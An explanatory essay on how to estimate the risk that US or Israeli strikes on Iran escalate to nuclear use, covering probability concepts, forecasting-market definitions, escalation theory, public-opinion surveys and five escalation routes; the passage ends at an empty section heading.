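# Estimating the risk that a military strike on a non-nuclear state leads to nuclear use

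## What exactly is being estimated?

A military strike on a country without nuclear weapons can start a war that leads to nuclear use. Governments planning such strikes, and the analysts and forecasters who watch them, want to know how likely that is. Nobody can calculate the probability directly from past cases, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. So people estimate it by breaking the path to nuclear use into steps, comparing earlier crises, questioning experts or running war games. The most recent case is the war on Iran. Iran has no nuclear weapons and has fought two countries that have them, the United States and Israel (which has never officially acknowledged its arsenal).

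The first campaign began on 13 June 2025, when Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities, missile factories, senior officers and nuclear scientists. On 21 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Isfahan and Natanz. Iran fired at a US air base in Qatar on 23 June, and President Donald Trump announced a ceasefire the same day. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, judged that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by only months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran*.

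The second campaign began on 28 February 2026 with US and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded with missiles and drones against Israel, US bases and the Gulf states, and in effect closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main sea route for oil and gas. On 21 March the attackers hit the Natanz enrichment plant again, according to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026). A two-week ceasefire on 7 April, which the United States declared indefinite later that month, stopped the large-scale bombing but did not end the war. The United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports in mid-April, lifted it in mid-June after signing an interim deal with Iran, and restored it on 14 July because of Iranian attacks on merchant ships (6abc, *US restores blockade on Iran after its attacks on ships*, 2026). By then the deal had nearly collapsed. *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke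 down* (Spenner and Boccia, 2026) describes two consecutive nights of US strikes in early July, the second on 90 targets, and Trump's declaration that the ceasefire was "over".

The fighting has since continued at a lower level, with pauses. As of late October, the US had not struck Iran since 8 September, but Azizi (2026) wrote that month in *How the War in Iran Could Escalate* that US and Israeli planners had reportedly drawn up new options. As of early December, talks have stalled and the two sides still exchange fire, though less intensely than in the spring, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The blockade has turned back or redirected at least 163 vessels. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*, updated 4 December, reports that Iran calls its seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable and that Trump has said it would "make sense" for Israel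 to resume strikes once it has a new government.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in this conflict. People outside Iran cannot say with much confidence what remains of its nuclear programme. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since June 2025, and out of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared that year (Reuters, 2026, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

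### Probability, in four ideas

When someone puts the chance of nuclear use in this war at 2 percent, the number is a *degree of belief*: how strongly that person expects the event, given what they know, on a scale from 0 to 1. It can't be the share of such wars in which nuclear weapons are used, because there is only one such war. For example, a forecaster who puts the chance that Israel resumes strikes on Iran by next June at 40 percent should regard 40 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the strikes come. Two people with different information can give different numbers without either being mistaken, and each should revise as news arrives.

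*Conditional probability* is the probability of one event given that another has happened, written $P(A \mid B)$. Trump tied new Israeli strikes to the formation of a new Israeli government, so a forecaster might treat the two cases separately. With invented figures: a 60 percent chance of strikes if Israel forms a government by June, 20 percent if it does not, and even odds that it does. The overall probability is then

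$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.4,$$

which is the 40 percent of the bet. The chance that Israel both forms a government and strikes is $0.5 \times 0.6$, or 30 percent. Estimates of nuclear escalation rely heavily on this sort of multiplication.

A *base rate* is how often an outcome has followed in comparable past cases. The hard part of calculating one is choosing which cases are comparable. The ceasefire of June 2025 lasted about eight months before breaking down, and the one of April 2026 lasted about three, so the base rate of breakdown is two out of two. Counting the June 2026 deal as a separate ceasefire makes it three out of three, and counting every ceasefire between states since 1945 would give a different figure from a much larger sample.

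The last idea is *tail risk*, the risk of an unlikely outcome that would do very great harm. Suppose, for illustration, that the war carries a 0.5 percent chance of a nuclear attack on a city that would kill 500,000 people. Multiplying the two gives 2,500 expected deaths. That is more than the 1,701 documented civilian deaths in Iran, an incomplete count by a human rights organisation that the Council on Foreign Relations cites. If the probability were 0.05 percent, the expected deaths would fall to 250. A tenfold error in the estimate therefore matters a good deal, even though both probabilities look "very unlikely".

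### Which event, and by when

*Nuclear use* means detonating a nuclear weapon against an adversary. Many of the figures people quote as "the risk of nuclear escalation" measure something else.

The betting markets are a convenient illustration, because they have to write their definitions down. In early March 2026, days after the second campaign began, the betting exchange Polymarket advertised a 22 percent chance of a nuclear detonation that year and then withdrew the contract after a public backlash, as The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026) recounts. A reader could easily take that for a 22 percent chance of a nuclear attack. But the rules of a Polymarket contract for 2026, which the listing site Struct reproduces, accept any nuclear detonation on Earth or in space, so that a routine test in a desert would settle the bet just as an attack on a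 city would. They exclude a weapon that fails to go off and a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. (An earlier contract from Polymarket used the same definition but bundled the detonation with a US-Iran nuclear deal and two other events, any one of which would have settled it. Its price could tell nobody anything about nuclear weapons alone.)

The estimated probability is lower when the question covers only deliberate attacks. *Nuclear weapon used offensively in 2026*, a question on the play-money market Manifold, excludes tests and accidents. It stood at 2 percent, down from 5 percent in an earlier snapshot. It also excludes retaliation for a nuclear attack, but this barely changes the probability because the first attack would already have settled the question.

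Different definitions explain only part of the gap between 22 and 2 percent. Different people bet on the two sites, for different stakes and at different times, and a question about 2026 has less time left to come true with every month that passes. Comparing questions on a single site gives a better hint of how much tests matter. Manifold's *Will any Nuclear weapons be used by the US till 2027?* covers only American weapons but counts tests, and its price was 9 percent, higher than the figure for an attack by *anyone*. If both prices were right at the same time, most of the 9 points would have to come from testing. Only 21 people had traded on the question, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but it is plausible that counting tests raises the probability, since SIPRI's *Nuclear disarmament, arms control, non-proliferation and security* notes that the possible resumption of nuclear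 testing is a current concern.

A state might set off a nuclear weapon over empty sea to frighten an opponent into giving way. Such a demonstration is not clearly a test or an attack. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2027, will a nuclear device be detonated* (2025), a question on a public forecasting site, counts it along with other kinds of detonation. The definition of nuclear use above excludes it, although it would end eight decades in which no state had set off a nuclear weapon in a war.

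SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, separates the risk of nuclear weapon use from the risk of an uncontrolled radioactive release caused by attacks on civilian nuclear plants. The war on Iran has involved both. Strikes have hit nuclear facilities in 2026 as well as in 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In July an Iranian official said that a US projectile had struck the area around the Bushehr nuclear power plant, Spenner and Boccia report. A direct hit on the reactor could contaminate a wide area, and newspapers would call it a nuclear disaster, but it would not count under any of the market questions above. Including it in "nuclear escalation" would raise the estimate by adding an event with quite different causes and consequences.

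The risk also depends on who uses the weapon and against whom. The United States or Israel might use one on Iran. Iran might build one and use it on Israel or on US forces. A nuclear-armed state outside the war might join it, or might treat an American or Israeli attack as a justification for one of its own. In *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*, Croucher (2026) asks what would then stop Russia from using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Evidence about one of these possibilities may be useless for estimating the others. Reuters' *Trump says US may need to strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) reported that in October Trump ruled out using a nuclear weapon in this war, but said the United States might have to strike Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried Iranian site. Anyone who believes him should lower their estimate for American use but barely change their estimate for Israeli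 use.

The period an estimate covers affects which risks it has to include. Iran was a *threshold state*, one able to build a bomb fairly quickly once it decided to. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, a study of Iran's nuclear strategy between 2023 and 2025, estimates that in October 2023 Iran needed only weeks to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb. But it would still have had to turn the uranium into a weapon, and US intelligence judged until mid-2024 that Iran was not doing the key work needed for that. An estimate covering only the month after a strike can therefore give little weight to an Iranian bomb, while one covering the next ten years has to take the possibility seriously. Similarly, an assessment of the June 2025 strikes that covered only the twelve days of fighting would have left out the war of 2026. A two-year estimate should include that war, at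 least to the extent that the first campaign helped bring it about.

Even for a fixed event, the length of the period can make the same opinion look alarming or negligible. tetraspace (2020), a user of the forecasting site Metaculus, asked whether at least one nuclear weapon would go off in war by 2050, and the forecast stood at 25 percent with roughly 24 years to run. If the chance $h$ is the same every year, then

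$$1-(1-h)^{24}=0.25,$$

which gives $h \approx 0.012$, or 1.2 percent a year and about 0.1 percent a month. A forecaster could state any of these three figures and mean the same thing. The constant yearly chance is a convenience, of course. If most of the danger lies in wars, it comes in bursts, and a month of heavy bombing in Iran should carry more of it than a quiet month.

### Total risk and added risk

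Suppose the event and the period are fixed: nuclear use by anyone in the conflict with Iran, within five years. A government considering a strike could still ask for two different numbers. The *total risk* is the probability of nuclear use if the strike goes ahead. The *added risk* is the total risk minus the probability of nuclear use if the government holds back:

$$\text{added risk} = P(\text{use if it strikes}) - P(\text{use if it does not}).$$

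Estimating the added risk requires estimating what would happen without a strike, which no one can observe if the strike goes ahead. The invented figures below describe three analysts who agree completely about what follows a strike.

| What the analyst expects without a strike | Risk without the strike | Risk with the strike | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran accepts inspections and a deal | 0.5% | 2% | +1.5 points |
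| The hostility goes on much as before | 1.9% | 2% | +0.1 points |
| Iran builds a bomb | 3% | 2% | −1 point |

An analyst who expects a deal thinks the strike quadruples the risk of nuclear use, while one who expects an Iranian bomb thinks it cuts that risk by a third. Reporting only the 2 percent estimate they share would hide this disagreement.

Much of the public argument about Iran concerns the risk of nuclear use without a strike. In an October interview that Reuters reported, Trump said his reason for denying Iran a bomb was that "if they had it, they would use it." Taken as an estimate, that means nuclear use is very likely if Iran gets the bomb. For the argument to favour a strike, Iran must also be likely to get the bomb if left alone, and the strike must prevent that or delay it for a long time. The evidence for a long delay is weak. After the June 2025 strikes, the IAEA spoke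 of a delay of months. Croucher recounts that a leaked US military intelligence assessment also put the setback at a few months, while the Pentagon settled on one to two years. SIPRI adds that the attacks ended the IAEA's continuous monitoring of Iranian facilities. A strike that delays Iran by a year but ends continuous monitoring could leave the risk of an Iranian bomb higher than before, though nobody can show that this has happened.

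A rise in a forecast after a strike can overstate the risk that the strike added. Suppose a forecaster moves from 0.3 to 2 percent on hearing the news of 28 February 2026 (invented numbers again). Part of that 1.7-point rise reflects danger that was already there and that the forecaster had underrated. The United States had already assembled its largest force in the region since 2003, and leaders willing to go this far might have ended up at war by some other route. Only the rest is danger that the strike caused, and the forecast alone doesn't show how to separate the two. Historical comparisons have the same problem, because governments tend to strike in crises that are already dangerous.

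The risk of a strike also has to be measured against a realistic alternative. In June 2025 the alternative was continued negotiation, which Israel opposed. In December 2026 it is a naval blockade, attacks on shipping and regular exchanges of fire, and Trump argues that the blockade makes further military action unnecessary. Because the alternative has changed, an estimate made for 2025 cannot be reused for the next strike. That strike may add less risk than the first, because so much of the danger already exists, or more, if Iran now has less to lose.

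### A target that cannot answer in kind

When two states both have nuclear weapons, each has reason to hold back because the other could destroy it in return. Much of the theory of nuclear escalation is about how this *mutual deterrence* might fail. Mutual deterrence does not apply to an attack on Iran, because Iran could not retaliate with a nuclear weapon if the United States or Israel used one there.

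*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* describes three ways Iran has tried to make up for this: armed groups abroad, a large stock of missiles and drones, and the ability to build a bomb, which Iranian officials openly threatened to use for the first time during the conflict that began in 2023. None of these prevented the attacks of 2025, and the study concludes that the nuclear programme invited attack. This is good evidence that a threshold capability does little to deter conventional bombing, but much weaker evidence about nuclear attack, which Iran's opponents have other reasons to avoid.

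Those reasons include fallout, the reaction of other governments, the taboo that has held since 1945 and a lack of need. The United States and Israel are far stronger than Iran in conventional arms, and Trump's explanation in October was "We don't have to." The absence of fear of nuclear retaliation does not imply that nuclear use is likely, but it makes restraint depend more on these other reasons, which are harder to measure and may vary with who holds office.

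Iran's lack of nuclear weapons also limits what could follow a first detonation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a war between two nuclear-armed states has a 0.5 percent chance of a first nuclear detonation, and that such a detonation has a 40 percent chance of leading to a nuclear exchange. The chance of an exchange is then 0.2 percent. Now suppose that when the target has no nuclear weapons, the chance of a first detonation doubles to 1 percent, but the chance that an exchange follows is only 5 percent. The chance of an exchange is then 0.05 percent, a quarter as high, even though nuclear use is more likely.

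The 5 percent is above zero because other nuclear-armed states might respond, and its proper size depends on the non-nuclear state. No nuclear-armed state has pledged to defend Iran or Ukraine, but the United States, Britain and France have armed Ukraine against Russia, so they might respond to a Russian nuclear attack there.

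## By what routes could a conventional strike end in nuclear use?

A conventional strike cannot turn into a nuclear detonation by itself. Somebody has to decide to use a weapon, or lose control of one. After an attack on a non-nuclear state there are five main ways this could happen:

1. The attacker turns to a nuclear weapon because conventional ones have failed.
2. The target's retaliation threatens the survival of a nuclear-armed party, such as Israel.
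3. Another nuclear power enters the war.
4. The target builds a bomb and uses it later.
5. An accident or a false alarm leads to a launch during the crisis.

### Theories of escalation

Most of the theory comes from three American authors who were thinking about a war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

In *On Escalation* (1965), the strategist Herman Kahn set out a ladder of 44 rungs, starting with an "ostensible crisis" and ending in "spasm or insensate war". He divided the ladder at several thresholds, one of them the first use of nuclear weapons. An escalation threshold is a step in the scale or kind of fighting that at least one side regards as significant. Kahn also distinguished three ways to escalate: fighting harder, fighting over a wider area, and opening a new conflict elsewhere, for instance by attacking an opponent's ally. In 2026 the two sides in the war on Iran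 have fought harder and over a wider area than in 2025, and nobody has used nuclear weapons. The ladder ranks such steps by severity but does not give their probabilities, and Kahn did not expect states to climb it one rung at a time.

Thomas Schelling, an economist, worked on the problem that a threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal. His solution, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A state does not have to promise a nuclear war. It can take steps, such as putting forces on alert or letting troops clash, that make one more likely and that neither side fully controls. A small risk may be enough. If giving way would cost the opponent $c$ and a catastrophe would cost it $L$, the opponent does better to give way once the risk $q$ of catastrophe is large enough:

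$$q > \frac{c}{L}.$$

If the catastrophe is 200 times as bad as giving way, any risk of it above 0.5 percent makes giving way the better choice. But both sides have to share the danger, and Iran has no nuclear weapons with which to create it. Iran can create it only indirectly, by endangering Israel, drawing in another nuclear power or moving closer to a bomb.

In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), the political scientist Barry Posen argued that ordinary conventional operations can cause escalation that nobody intends by damaging an enemy's nuclear forces, or the radars and command posts those forces depend on. The enemy cannot tell whether the damage is deliberate and may fear losing its weapons unless it uses them soon. US bombing of Iran can't have this effect on Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, but a non-nuclear state can have this effect on a nuclear-armed attacker by fighting back.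 In June 2025, Ukrainian drones hit bombers in Russia's nuclear force. Russia retaliated only with conventional weapons, perhaps because most of its nuclear arsenal was never in danger.

Leaders might also use a nuclear weapon deliberately. In the September lecture slides *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Bunn (2026) lists six motives for using one first and notes that governments have planned or considered actions of every kind. The last column of the table below applies these motives to Iran.

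| Motive | What the leader believes | How it could arise in the war on Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Preemptive | An attack is coming | Israel thinks Iran is about to launch a nuclear weapon |
| Preventive | The enemy is gaining dangerous capabilities | The US attacks a buried site where it suspects bomb-making |
| Defensive | The state, the regime or another vital interest is at stake | Iranian missiles overwhelm Israel |
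| Offensive | Nuclear use will secure a very important victory | The US tries to end a costly ground war |
| Coercive | Nuclear use will force the enemy to comply | The US tries to make Iran reopen the Strait of Hormuz |
| Force-protective | The weapons will be lost if they stay unused | Iran, having built a few bombs, comes under attack |

Bunn also describes three situations in which a leader might expect to benefit from using nuclear weapons. One is a war against a state that, like Iran, has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally.

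### Pickaxe Mountain

One possible target for the first route is Pickaxe Mountain, a granite peak a little over a mile from Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. In 2020, Iran's nuclear chief said the country was building a centrifuge hall inside it. *What a US nuclear strike on Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain could look like* (Cook, 2026) cites estimates that put the core of the site as much as 100 metres underground. The GBU-57, the most powerful US conventional "bunker buster", might not destroy the site. The United States dropped 14 of these bombs on Fordow and Natanz in June 2025, but had not attacked Pickaxe by early November 2026.

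For this route to end in nuclear use, the US president would have to believe that the mountain contains something worth destroying, that conventional bombs can't destroy it and that a nuclear weapon can. He would then have to prefer a nuclear strike to every other option, including more bombing, a raid, the blockade and a deal.

There is some evidence for the first two beliefs. Yeung (2026), in *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s secretive facility*, reported in July that Israel thinks Iran has stored advanced centrifuges and part of its enriched uranium there. Analysts told Cook that Iran is probably not enriching uranium at the site while construction continues. The Pentagon also seems to consider the mountain a difficult target. Trevithick (2026), in *Work At Underground Test Site A New Indicator Of Possible Strikes*, linked activity at a New Mexico test site to preparations to attack it.

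The third belief is much harder to defend. No plans of the facility are public, and outsiders don't know whether it has more than one level. Cook reports that even a nuclear strike would be unlikely to wreck Iran's whole programme or destroy its remaining highly enriched uranium. Bunn lists the location of that uranium as an open question.

The public argument began with a 15 October interview in which Donald Trump ruled out nuclear use but said of Pickaxe, according to Reuters, "We'll take a shot at that one." On 1 November the commentator Tucker Carlson, a former ally of Trump, wrote on X that the administration "may be within days of launching a nuclear strike on Iran" under pressure from Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. DeCamp's report *Tucker Carlson Says Trump Is Considering a Nuclear Strike* (2026) adds that Carlson expected a decision by 7 November and cited an Israeli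 intelligence claim, which Tehran denies, that Iran had resumed enrichment under the mountain. Carlson offered no evidence. The White House replied that he had "no insight into military planning" or into the president's thinking. The United States attacked Iran the day after his post, but with what it called "defensive" strikes on Qeshm Island, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Tucker Carlson*. The 7 November date passed without a nuclear strike, but this is weak evidence about whether officials ever discussed one, since they could have considered it and rejected it.

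Specialists mostly dismissed the idea of a nuclear strike on Iran. *A Nuclear Strike On Iran?* (Altman 2026) called it absurd and warned that it would leave the administration facing a far greater disaster than the closure of the strait. In interviews with Cook, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said a strike would be illegal and would make other states readier to use nuclear weapons, and Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, called it "catastrophically stupid" and expected it to push more countries into acquiring the bomb. William Alberque, a former NATO official, told Cook that those countries could include South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and even Japan, and thought the strike would end the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons.

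These are reasons a nuclear strike would be a terrible decision. They make a strike unlikely only if the president cares about those consequences and expects them to follow.

Doubt about whether the strike would work is better evidence that it won't happen than the diplomatic damage it would cause, because the doubt should deter even a president who ignores the damage.

The law restrains a president from using nuclear weapons less at Pickaxe than almost anywhere else in Iran. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argues in a co-written article that the United States must attack legitimate military targets with conventional weapons or with the lowest-yield nuclear weapons that would be effective. That rules out a nuclear weapon for nearly every target in Iran. The exception is a military site that no conventional bomb can destroy, although a nuclear strike there would still have to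 be proportionate.

A president might also use a nuclear weapon to coerce Iran. On 7 April Trump threatened that a "whole civilization will die tonight" unless Iran made a deal and opened the Strait of Hormuz, and many people took this as a nuclear threat. He backed away the same day, and on 23 April he said that nobody should ever be allowed to use a nuclear weapon (Davenport 2026, *Trump Dismisses Using Nuclear Arms Against Iran as Talks Stall*). Squassoni judges that the threat was empty and that using nuclear weapons in combat would serve no strategic or tactical purpose (2026, *Nuclear costs of the Iran War*). The blogger grammarofwar points out that no Iranian war aim was worth the destruction of Iranian society, so the threat ought to have worked if Iran had believed it (*9. Was Iran About to Get Nuked?*). A ceasefire followed within hours, but the talks after it failed on the main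 issues.

Russia's war on Ukraine illustrates the first route when the attacker is losing ground. Bunn recalls that US agencies estimated a 50 percent chance of Russian nuclear use if Ukraine's 2022 counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Ukraine's army never got that far. Iran can't put the United States in a comparable position because it has no way to overrun American territory or destroy the American army.

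### Is there a nuclear taboo?

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. The United States held back in Vietnam and in the 1991 Gulf War even though its enemies had no nuclear weapons. She attributes this partly to a moral stigma that amounts to "a de facto prohibition against the first use of nuclear weapons" (quoted in The Sunday Guardian).

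Restraint in these cases may have had causes other than a moral prohibition. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) attributes American restraint in Korea and Vietnam to memories of Hiroshima, but also to fear of escalation with the Soviet Union and China and concern for the country's reputation. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States was winning easily without nuclear weapons and had little need for them. The cause of restraint affects the risk estimate because restraint based on prudence may fail when a nuclear weapon looks useful, while a moral prohibition should still hold.

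Polls that once seemed to support the nuclear taboo did not mention any downside to holding back. In 2010, for example, 57 percent of Americans told the Chicago Council on Global Affairs that their country should use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, and another 20 percent said it never should, according to Westberg (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*. Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, added a downside to their questions.

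A July 2015 survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino presented a representative sample of Americans with a scenario modeled on President Truman's choice in 1945. Participants read an invented news story in which Iran responds to US sanctions by attacking an American warship, and Congress declares war. The president can send troops to march on Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 Americans, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to try to end the war. About 60 percent of participants told that the bomb would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians approved of using it, as did almost 60 percent of those told it would kill 2 million. Sagan called the difference statistically insignificant in a talk covered by The Harvard Crimson (2017). An even larger share approved of a conventional bombing that would kill 100,000, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S.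 president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017).

The 60 percent result depended on the survey offering only two options, a ground war or the bombing of a city. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery later repeated the experiment and also asked an open-ended question about what the United States should do. Most people then rejected both options and preferred negotiation, withdrawal or air attacks on military targets, UMass Amherst reports.

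In autumn 2024, Slovic and colleagues asked 2,957 Americans to choose between continuing a ground war and launching a nuclear strike that would end it, and varied the number of American lives at stake.

| Expected US deaths if the ground war goes on | Prefer a strike killing 100,000 | Prefer a strike killing 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 40,000 | 50.0% | 35.9% |

With only 100 American lives at stake, more than 20 percent still chose the nuclear strike. Support never exceeded half, even with twice the American losses of the original story. The surveys that mentioned no deaths took place a month after the others, so comparisons with them are less reliable. The lower support may not mean that attitudes have softened since 2015, because Sagan and Valentino's 60 percent measures approval, and people may approve of a president's decision that they wouldn't have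 made themselves. The later sample also came from a paid online panel with roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

In a second round, Slovic and colleagues offered everyone three options: the ground war, the strike killing 100,000 and the strike killing 2 million. Support for some kind of nuclear attack rose from 27.6 to 40 percent among people who had first seen only the larger strike, but only from 31.6 to 32.2 percent among those who had first seen only the smaller one. Since both groups now had the same options, the final gap of about eight points probably comes from what they had seen first. One participant described the smaller strike as "kind of like a bargain". An adviser who opens with an extreme plan could have the same effect on a president, though nobody has tested this on presidents.

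The surveys fit Pickaxe Mountain only loosely. They concern a strike on a city, and a strike on a remote military site might kill far fewer civilians, which could make it easier to accept. But the wish to save American soldiers drives support in the surveys, and in October Trump was not considering ground troops. That could change if he sent forces to seize the uranium, which Davenport says would probably take thousands of troops several weeks. Slovic and colleagues also found less support for a strike that cut expected American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than for one that cut them from 8,000 to zero, although both save 8,000 lives. A strike on Pickaxe that did not end the war would be more like the first, less popular case.

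Sagan and Valentino conclude that public opinion is unlikely to seriously constrain a president who is considering nuclear use in wartime. Approval in a survey does not show that a president would want to use a nuclear weapon or that the public would demand it, and it does not measure the objections of allies and generals. Analysts should raise their estimate of the risk if they had been counting on voters to prevent nuclear use, but they have little reason to change it if they had been counting on military uselessness or diplomatic damage.

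### Sole authority

The US president alone can authorise a nuclear strike. Military leaders advise him, but he does not need their approval or that of Congress. His personal judgement therefore matters more for this decision than for almost any other.

Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, argue that the war has increased nuclear risk because Trump shows many of the psychological characteristics that may trigger an indefensible use of nuclear weapons. Their article appeared in May, after the "whole civilization" threat. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, discusses four biases that affect leaders:

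- overconfidence
- the planning fallacy, which is the habit of underestimating how long a plan will take and what it will cost
- the illusion of validity, or too much trust in one's own reading of the evidence
- the prominence effect, in which one salient goal crowds out the others

She is writing mainly about authoritarian leaders, whom institutions restrain less. An American president is in a similar position when deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, because he has sole authority to order it. When an interviewer asked Trump whether anything could constrain his power on the world stage, he answered "My own morality. My own mind", according to the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs.

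I would not convert any of this into a percentage.

Psychologists cannot use a bias found in a large group to measure how strongly it would affect one president's decision on a given day. Trump's conduct in this war is mixed evidence because he made an extreme threat, withdrew it within hours and has since ruled out nuclear use twice. Slovic and colleagues also found that support for a strike rises steeply with punitive attitudes, such as favouring the death penalty. Among the most punitive participants, Democrats and Republicans supported the smaller strike almost equally, at about 47 percent. This suggests that a leader's temperament may matter more than their party. Slovic and colleagues recommend that nuclear plans always include real non-nuclear options, that procedures guarantee time for dissent, and that no single person have the authority to launch.

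### Retaliation that threatens Israel

Israeli governments have long said only that Israel will not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. Israel publishes no doctrine on when it would use them. Outsiders generally assume it would do so as a last resort if the state might not survive, but they can only guess what Israeli leaders would consider such a threat.

On the second route, Iran responds to a strike by attacking Israel, enough of the attack gets through Israel's defences to endanger the state, and Israeli leaders conclude that conventional weapons can't stop it in time. PeaceVoice's *How a US attack on Iran could result in a nuclear war*, an opinion piece from just before the second campaign, argued that Iran would have nothing to lose by striking Israel. It quoted Netanyahu's warning that Israel would then respond with "unimaginable" force and suggested that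 this might mean nuclear weapons.

When Iran struck Israel, Israel replied with conventional weapons, as it had in 2025. It also used only conventional weapons after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Israel's threshold for nuclear use therefore lies well above any attack on it in recent years. Iran would have to carry out much more destructive attacks to reach that threshold, using forces that Israel and the United States have been bombing.

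Israel's nuclear arsenal may not deter its enemies from attacking. An analysis carried by Stanford University describes two interviews with Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader who planned the October 7 attack. They suggest that he had thought for almost two decades about Israel's nuclear weapons, including the chance that Israel would use them on Hamas, and still attacked. Responsible Statecraft argues that nothing in Iran's observable behaviour suggests that the prospect of American or Israeli nuclear use shaped its wartime decisions. But Iran could have held back some attacks out of fear without outsiders knowing, which weakens this evidence.

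Posen's mechanism could shorten this route. An Iranian missile that hit an Israeli base holding nuclear weapons, or their command system, might alarm Israel more than one that hit a city. Because Israel keeps its arsenal secret, Iran might not know it was aiming at such a target.

### Another nuclear power enters

The third route requires a state such as Russia, China or Pakistan to go beyond sympathy and join the fighting. Its forces would have to clash with American or Israeli ones, and one side would have to start losing something it was willing to defend with nuclear weapons. The danger would then be the one Kahn, Schelling and Posen wrote about, between two parties that can destroy each other.

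This route faces obstacles early, because another nuclear-armed state would have to join the fighting. None did in either campaign, even after the United States and Israel had killed Iran's leader, and Pakistan mediated in April. Bunn leaves open whether, in a world with nine nuclear-armed states, others would join a future war. Their staying out in 2025 and 2026 is a reason to expect them to stay out of this one, though an attack that killed many Russian or Chinese citizens in Iran would be a new situation.

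In Ukraine the nuclear powers that arm the defender are much closer to the fighting, and some of their allies border Russia or Ukraine. A stray missile or a deliberate strike on a supply route in Poland could bring NATO and Russian forces into direct contact. Both sides have so far taken care to avoid this.

Croucher raised the danger that an American nuclear strike on Iran would encourage Russia to use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Because this danger arises only after a first nuclear use, it adds to the harm from that use but not to its probability.

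### The target builds a bomb

The fourth route is the slowest and has the most steps. Iran would have to decide to build a weapon, recover enough of its uranium, enrich it further, make a working device and a means of delivery, keep all this hidden or protected from new attacks, and then use the bomb.

Being attacked gives Iran a stronger motive for the first step. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, Iran's leaders probably thought until about April 2024 that being close to a bomb was helping them, and it seems to have discouraged a tougher American response to attacks by Iran's allies. Their confidence in stopping short of a bomb fell later that year as Iran's other forces weakened. Bunn thinks the wars have probably increased Iran's incentive to get a weapon to deter further attacks. He guesses that Iran is now more likely to have nuclear weapons in ten years than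 it was before the wars.

Iran also still has enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs, according to Bunn, though it has stopped enriching more. Before the strikes of June 2025, it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent that weapons designers want. Bunn says the 2025 campaign greatly reduced Iran's nuclear capabilities but the 2026 campaign had no comparable effect. Talks might close this route, but in April the two sides were far apart. Davenport reports that the United States asked Iran to suspend enrichment for 20 years, and that Iran offered five years and refused to send its uranium abroad.

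Even if Iran built a bomb, it probably would not use it. Israel and the United States could destroy Iran in return, so an Iranian leader would face the deterrence that is missing today. No other state that has built the bomb since 1945 has used it. The greatest danger might come soon after Iran built its first few weapons. Israel or the United States would be tempted to destroy them, and Iran, fearing that, would have a reason to use them first. This is Posen's problem and Bunn's force-protective motive, and it would arise from the same kind of conventional strike that is meant to keep Iran from getting a bomb.

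### Accident and false alarm

Bunn describes three ways a nuclear war could start without a leader meaning to start one. A commander might use a weapon without authorisation. A leader might order a launch because of a false warning. Or a weapon might detonate or launch by accident, and the other side might take it for an attack. He cites Sagan's work to argue that accidents are more likely during a major crisis, and more likely to lead to escalation then. Forces on alert move weapons around more, and people who expect an attack are more likely to mistake an accident for one.

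An accidental explosion at a country's own base would matter here only if it set off an attack.

Iran's lack of nuclear weapons removes the classic false alarm, in which one side thinks the other has launched a nuclear strike. An Israeli officer who sees Iranian missiles on radar has good reason to assume that they carry conventional warheads, as all of them have so far. But if Israel came to suspect that Iran had a secret bomb, a large salvo could look like cover for a single nuclear missile, and leaders would have only minutes to decide how to respond. The longer inspectors stay out of Iran's nuclear sites, the harder that suspicion will be to disprove.

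## How is an escalation chain turned into a number?

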